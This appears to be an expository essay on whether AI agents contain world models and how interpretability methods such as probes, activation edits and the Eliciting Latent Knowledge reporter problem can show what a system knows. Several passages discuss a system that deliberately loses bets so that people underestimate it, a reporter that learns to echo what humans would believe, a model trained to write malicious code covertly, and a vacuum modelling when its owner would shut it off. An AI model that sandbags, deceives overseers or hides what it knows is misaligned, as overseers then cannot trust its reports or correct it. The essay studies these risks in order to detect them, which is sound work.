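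If the two lamps change in the same step, an agent can be perfect at every goal in this setting without knowing which lamp causes the other. It only has to know how likely each combination of lamp states is. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to an environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

The goals in the proof are also odd. The robot has unlimited time, so it doesn't need to return to the door efficiently. The hard part is judging whether the door will open more than k times, which is already a question about p. In effect, the theorem shows that any agent able to answer enough questions about probabilities must have information about those probabilities. A robot could take the shortest route to every room in a building and still choose the wrong button every time it had to judge how often the door would open.

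### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they cannot fully observe. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to compute a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the demand for competence at every goal. It shows that an agent with low average regret on a set of prediction tasks must have internal states that carry predictive information.

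*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is less competent than the theorem requires, we can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. So we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which environment it has learned about. The paper also argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at a few critical points, and it gives guarantees for those. For example, a pilot may be superb in a narrow harbour entrance but careless in open water. We could then learn about the currents at the entrance from the pilot's choices, but little about those out at sea.

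We can often recover more by looking inside the agent. Many AI agents calculate *Q-values*, which estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring for a given goal. According to the Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value, usually slightly reduced, of the best action in the next state. If we know the values for several goals, we can work backwards to find the next state that fits them all, much as we can find a ship's position from its distances to several landmarks.

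*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) applied this idea to a simulated arm with two joints. The agent had trained on only four goals for its fingertip's position, but its Q-values contained enough information to recover an accurate model of how the arm moved. Agents with larger networks tended to reach their goals more successfully and to have more accurate models. This correlation supports the general idea behind the theorems in a case their assumptions do not cover, but it comes from one fairly simple task.

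### From a recovered model to a model in use

Other researchers sometimes cite the 2025 theorem for more than it proves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for instance, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. Given the theorem's assumptions, this is correct if "world model" means any information that we could work out from what an agent would do. But many people use the term for something that an agent consults when it plans. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show how an agent uses the model, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

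A policy is a description of what an agent would do in every situation for every goal, rather than a part of the agent. To recover the model, we ask the agent thousands of questions and combine the answers, but the agent may never combine them itself.

We could estimate every transition probability in a robot's world from its choices, even if the robot made each choice by looking up one entry in a table. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate. If we ask about ten pushes each time, we need at most ten choices for each probability, so a table with 20,000 entries could hold all the answers. A second table could tell the robot how to get back to each state.

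By Shea's standard, the robot would not exploit a structural correspondence between the entries and the building, because nothing in it responds to relations among the entries. We could check this by changing one entry, which would alter only one answer. If the robot planned from a stored probability instead, changing that probability might alter its choices for many goals. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it argues that people who define reasoning as requiring a world model confuse the information a system has with the computation it performs.

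Richens and colleagues argue that such experiments risk circularity, because expecting an agent to adapt its behaviour consistently when we edit its supposed model already assumes that it has a causal model. This is a fair objection to a proof that assumes consistent behaviour, but it has less force against an experiment, because the experimenter makes the edit to test whether the behaviour changes consistently, and it may not.

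We can also miss a model that an agent does use. An agent may know its environment well but plan badly, and its poor choices would then break the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues accept that probing such an agent's internal states might find a model that their method misses. They also suggest a way to recover mistaken models, though it assumes that the agent has a model. If the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, we can use the same questions to recover that model, whether or not it is true.

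Limited memory is a better reason to expect very general agents to use their models. The table of 20,000 entries covers only the questions in the proof. An agent that could choose well between any two lists of ten rooms could not store all the answers, so it would have to compute them from something smaller, and the 2,000 probabilities would be enough. This makes an internal model likely but does not prove it exists. Real agents never face most of the possible tasks, and they might handle the ones they do face with a collection of simpler rules, as the Othello network seems to do near the end of a game.

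If an agent does compute its choices from such probabilities, it satisfies the resemblance, prediction and success accounts. Its internal states match how the environment changes and yield correct predictions, and its success depends on them. Newman's objection does not make the match trivial, because we fix the environment's states and actions before we ask any questions.

But Flint's tester could not use this method on the shipping container, because the tester would first have to know how to give the things inside it a goal.

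## Judging what an AI system knows

A robot vacuum is easier to examine than a shipping container because a tester knows which part is the neural network and can read and change every number in it. Flint wanted to know whether such a machine had worked out its owners' psychology or had only stored videos of them. Flint used "knowledge" to mean whatever is both informative and ready to be used for action.

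One reader suggested testing what a system knows by asking it questions or offering it bets. Flint replied that a deceptive system might deliberately lose bets so that people would underestimate it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a simpler reason why bets don't work for language models. People reveal their beliefs when they bet because they want to win, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for beliefs inside the network.

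### What a probe can find

The usual tool is a probe, like those used to read the Othello board. To find out whether a robot vacuum's network keeps track of when its owner is annoyed, we could train a probe on the network's activations from moments when we know the owner's mood, then test it on other such moments. If the probe does much better than chance, the activations carry information about that mood.

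But, as with the Othello board, a powerful probe may compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses the data processing inequality to show that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. In the same way, a powerful enough probe could learn to recognise annoyance from raw video.

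One remedy is to measure how much the activations add to a baseline, as *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes. Suppose a probe predicting the owner's annoyance has an average penalty of 0.9 bits when given only the raw video, and a probe of the same kind has 0.4 when given both the video and the activations. The activations then add 0.5 bits of usable information for probes of this kind. If the vacuum only stored video, its activations would add nothing, because the probe already has the video.

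This still doesn't show that the vacuum uses the information. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies annoyance, such as a loud voice.

### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on the philosophy of cognitive science to say what else a tester should check. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property of a system's input if:

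- the activations carry information about the property;
- the system uses this information to perform its task;
- the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as an exact definition.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion, which comes from the information account of knowledge. The criterion has to rely on an average over many inputs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, so a state that represented only what it carried information about could never misrepresent anything.

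The use criterion is close to Shea's requirement that a system exploit a correspondence. We test it by erasing the information and checking whether the system does worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If we erase the information that the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99 per cent, we have probably damaged something else.

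Researchers cannot easily be sure that an edit erases only one property, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. A good edit makes the output of every plausible probe for the property less certain and barely changes the outputs of probes for other properties. No experimenter can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so the evidence for a representation is always a matter of degree.

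We appeal to misrepresentation to explain a system's failures. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and we suspect it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. We edit the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, we have good evidence that the original activations misrepresented the word. This criterion draws mostly on teleosemantics and Shea's work, because it counts a state as wrong only relative to a task.

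*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. It also objects that tying representations to one task makes claims about them less general. This is a real drawback in the vacuum's case, because we might establish that it represents annoyance for the task of choosing when to clean and still not know whether it could use the same representation to get its own way.

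### Four criteria for belief

Harding's criteria apply to any property of the input, including the loudness of a voice. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for when a network represents a claim as true, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the beliefs we read from the network are mostly true on subjects where we expect it to be right. This requirement follows from the success account, in which true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the network does so well. But a probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reason. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true or false, using only sentences without negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per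 cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. So the probes had found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

*Coherence* requires consistent results when we reword or combine claims. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite verdict from "the cup is not to the right of the dog". We can see this as a form of resemblance, with relations among the activations matching logical relations among the claims. A tester can check coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. But many things other than truth are coherent enough to pass this test, such as what most Westerners believe.

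The *uniformity* criterion requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this is partly for our convenience, so the criterion has most in common with usable information. If a probe works in the same way on every subject, we can use it where we don't already know the answer. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence that networks are less uniform than this. In some cases, the direction in the activations that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. A network might therefore track the truth in different ways for different kinds of statements and fail the criterion.

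The last criterion, *use*, recalls Ramsey's idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If we edit its activations so that it no longer represents umbrellas as keeping people dry, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on what the system is trying to do. An honest system and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but use them differently.

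### The diamond in the vault

In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem for anyone who trains a network to report what another network knows. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. People watch the forecast and approve the actions if the diamond still appears in the vault. But a thief might put a screen in front of the camera with a picture of the diamond on it. The forecast would still show the diamond, even though the predictor might have represented the theft to produce that forecast.

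To find out from the predictor whether the diamond is really there, we train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions about the vault. Suppose we train it on 10,000 cases where people correctly judged the answer from the video. At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and in those cases people cannot supply the right answer for training.

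Harder training cases help only up to a point. We could stage some thefts with a screen and label them correctly, but the reporter might then learn to output what a person who knows about screens would believe. It would still be wrong about a trick that no person could detect. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered favouring reporters that do little computation, since imitating a person's reasoning takes computation. But translating the predictor's representations into human terms might take even more if they are very unlike ours.

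Accuracy, coherence and uniformity do not distinguish a representation of the world from a representation of what people believe, because a well-informed person's beliefs are also mostly true, fairly coherent and about all sorts of subjects. How the system uses a representation is a more promising test. Editing the activations that represent the diamond as present should change the predictor's forecast for a scale underneath the diamond, while editing those that represent people as believing it is present should change its forecast of what people will say. These edits could show which representation a reporter relies on, but only if the predictor keeps the two separate and we can find both.

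Similarly, if the vacuum's owner trains a reporter only on questions people can already answer about the machine, the reporter may end up giving the answers people would reach by watching the machine clean.

### What language models know but do not say

This problem matters in practice only if systems contain information that they do not express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for such information in language models in *Inside-Out* (2025). They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by collecting correct and incorrect answers to a question and giving each a score based on the model. The degree of knowledge is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher.

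An *external* score uses only the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a probe that reads the model's activations after it has processed the question and the answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than any external score.

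One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. This is harder than it looks because BMW has an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. These answer probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and the model's probabilities of saying "True" ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although the model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

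Gekhman and colleagues asked three models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, record labels and who wrote particular books. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The internal score was better than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. On average it was 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best external score, though the gap ranged from 14 to 57 per cent across models. In 9 per cent of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

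The probe is unlikely to have learned to recognise the answers that the experimenters added. They trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer, and used the model's own first choice as the example of a correct answer. If the probe had relied on that shortcut, it should have favoured the answers that the model readily gives.

It is less clear that we should call this hidden information knowledge. The probe reads the activations only after someone has shown the model the correct answer, so the result is about recognising an answer rather than recalling it. A person who forgets a name but can pick it out of a list knows it in some sense, but here the probe does the picking, not the model. By Harding's use criterion, information that the model does not use when answering is not a representation for the task of answering. A system built to use that information could still benefit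 from it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and when they added the missing correct answers to the samples, it reached 32.0 per cent.

A model can also use a fact without mentioning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a way to read such unspoken steps in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to isolate a general tendency to produce the token.

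For example, researchers gave a model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to have represented the animal first and then used it to find the number. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8".

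The researchers also built ordinary probes for the hidden steps in 90 questions. They split each probe's direction into two parts, one made up of the word directions and the other containing the remainder. The first part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers also held the word directions fixed. So most of what a probe responds to may have little to do with how the network reaches its answer.

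Not everything a model uses passes through these word directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length although no number appeared among the active words. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer.

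A tester who used only this method could therefore miss information that a system relies on. The method also works best for concepts with a one-token name, which much of human psychology lacks. It has had some success with models that people had trained to misbehave. In one that tended to write malicious code, for instance, it revealed the words "secretly" and "trick". The researchers who tested that model already knew what it tended to do, whereas the vacuum's owner would not.

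### Testing the two vacuums

Suppose two robot vacuums have filmed the same household for a year. One has stored all the video. The other has used the video to train a network that predicts what people will do, and has then deleted the video. We want to determine whether each vacuum knows when its owner would switch it off for making a noise.

We can start by checking whether each machine contains the information. Both do, and the one that kept the recordings has at least as much as the one with the model, as with Flint's video camera. By this test alone, the machine with the recordings would know its owner at least as well as the other.

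Next we can check whether the information is usable. A simple probe might predict the owner's reaction correctly 90 per cent of the time from the second vacuum's activations, but hardly better than chance from the first one's stored video. This separates the two machines, but it could also lead us to credit a vacuum with knowledge of psychology that it doesn't have. If the owner works at home every morning and hates noise while working, a probe that reads only the time of day could also be right 90 per cent of the time. We could test the probe during a holiday, when the owner isn't working, much as Herrmann and Levinstein added negations. A probe can also miss knowledge that the vacuum does have. The network may sort people's moods into categories that we have no words for, and a probe for "annoyed" would then fail, as probes for black discs did when the Othello network encoded "mine" and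 "yours".

We can then change the information and see whether the machine behaves differently. If we edit the second vacuum's activations so that they represent the owner as tolerant, it should start cleaning during a phone call. If we edit a few frames in the first vacuum's store, it should carry on as before. This test alone would give too much credit to a vacuum that just stops whenever it detects a loud voice, because editing its loudness detector would change its behaviour even though it has no model of anybody's mind.

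The same test can also miss a model that the vacuum has built but does not yet act on, which was Flint's worry. Harding suggests reducing this risk by tracing the effects of an edit inside the network. If we change how the vacuum represents the owner's mood, and a probe in a later layer then gives a different forecast of where the owner will walk, the network is using the mood to predict the path, even if the vacuum never moves. This method also respects Flint's wish not to rely on outward behaviour, although we still have to know which forecasts to look for.

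Finally, we can test whether the information serves new goals. We might ask each vacuum to deliver a message when the owner is most willing to listen. A machine with a model of the owner's moods could use it to choose the moment, but one that only stops at loud voices would have little information to guide its choice. The relocation test might not detect such knowledge, because a vacuum that understood people in general would do well in any household.

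In a test of this kind on Claude, researchers made the same exchange, such as "France" for "China", in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed to fit the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The edit worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The failures are hard to interpret, because the model may do arithmetic without these word directions, or it may represent numbers in a way that the method does not capture.

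Failure at a new goal is weak evidence that a vacuum lacks a model, because it might plan badly or be hiding what it can do. Success can also mislead us. If the vacuum with the videos has a fast enough processor, it might respond to the new goal by training a model on its recordings overnight, then deliver the message at a good moment the next day. This would show that it can learn psychology, but not that it knew any before we gave it the goal. To find out whether it did, we would have to probe it beforehand.
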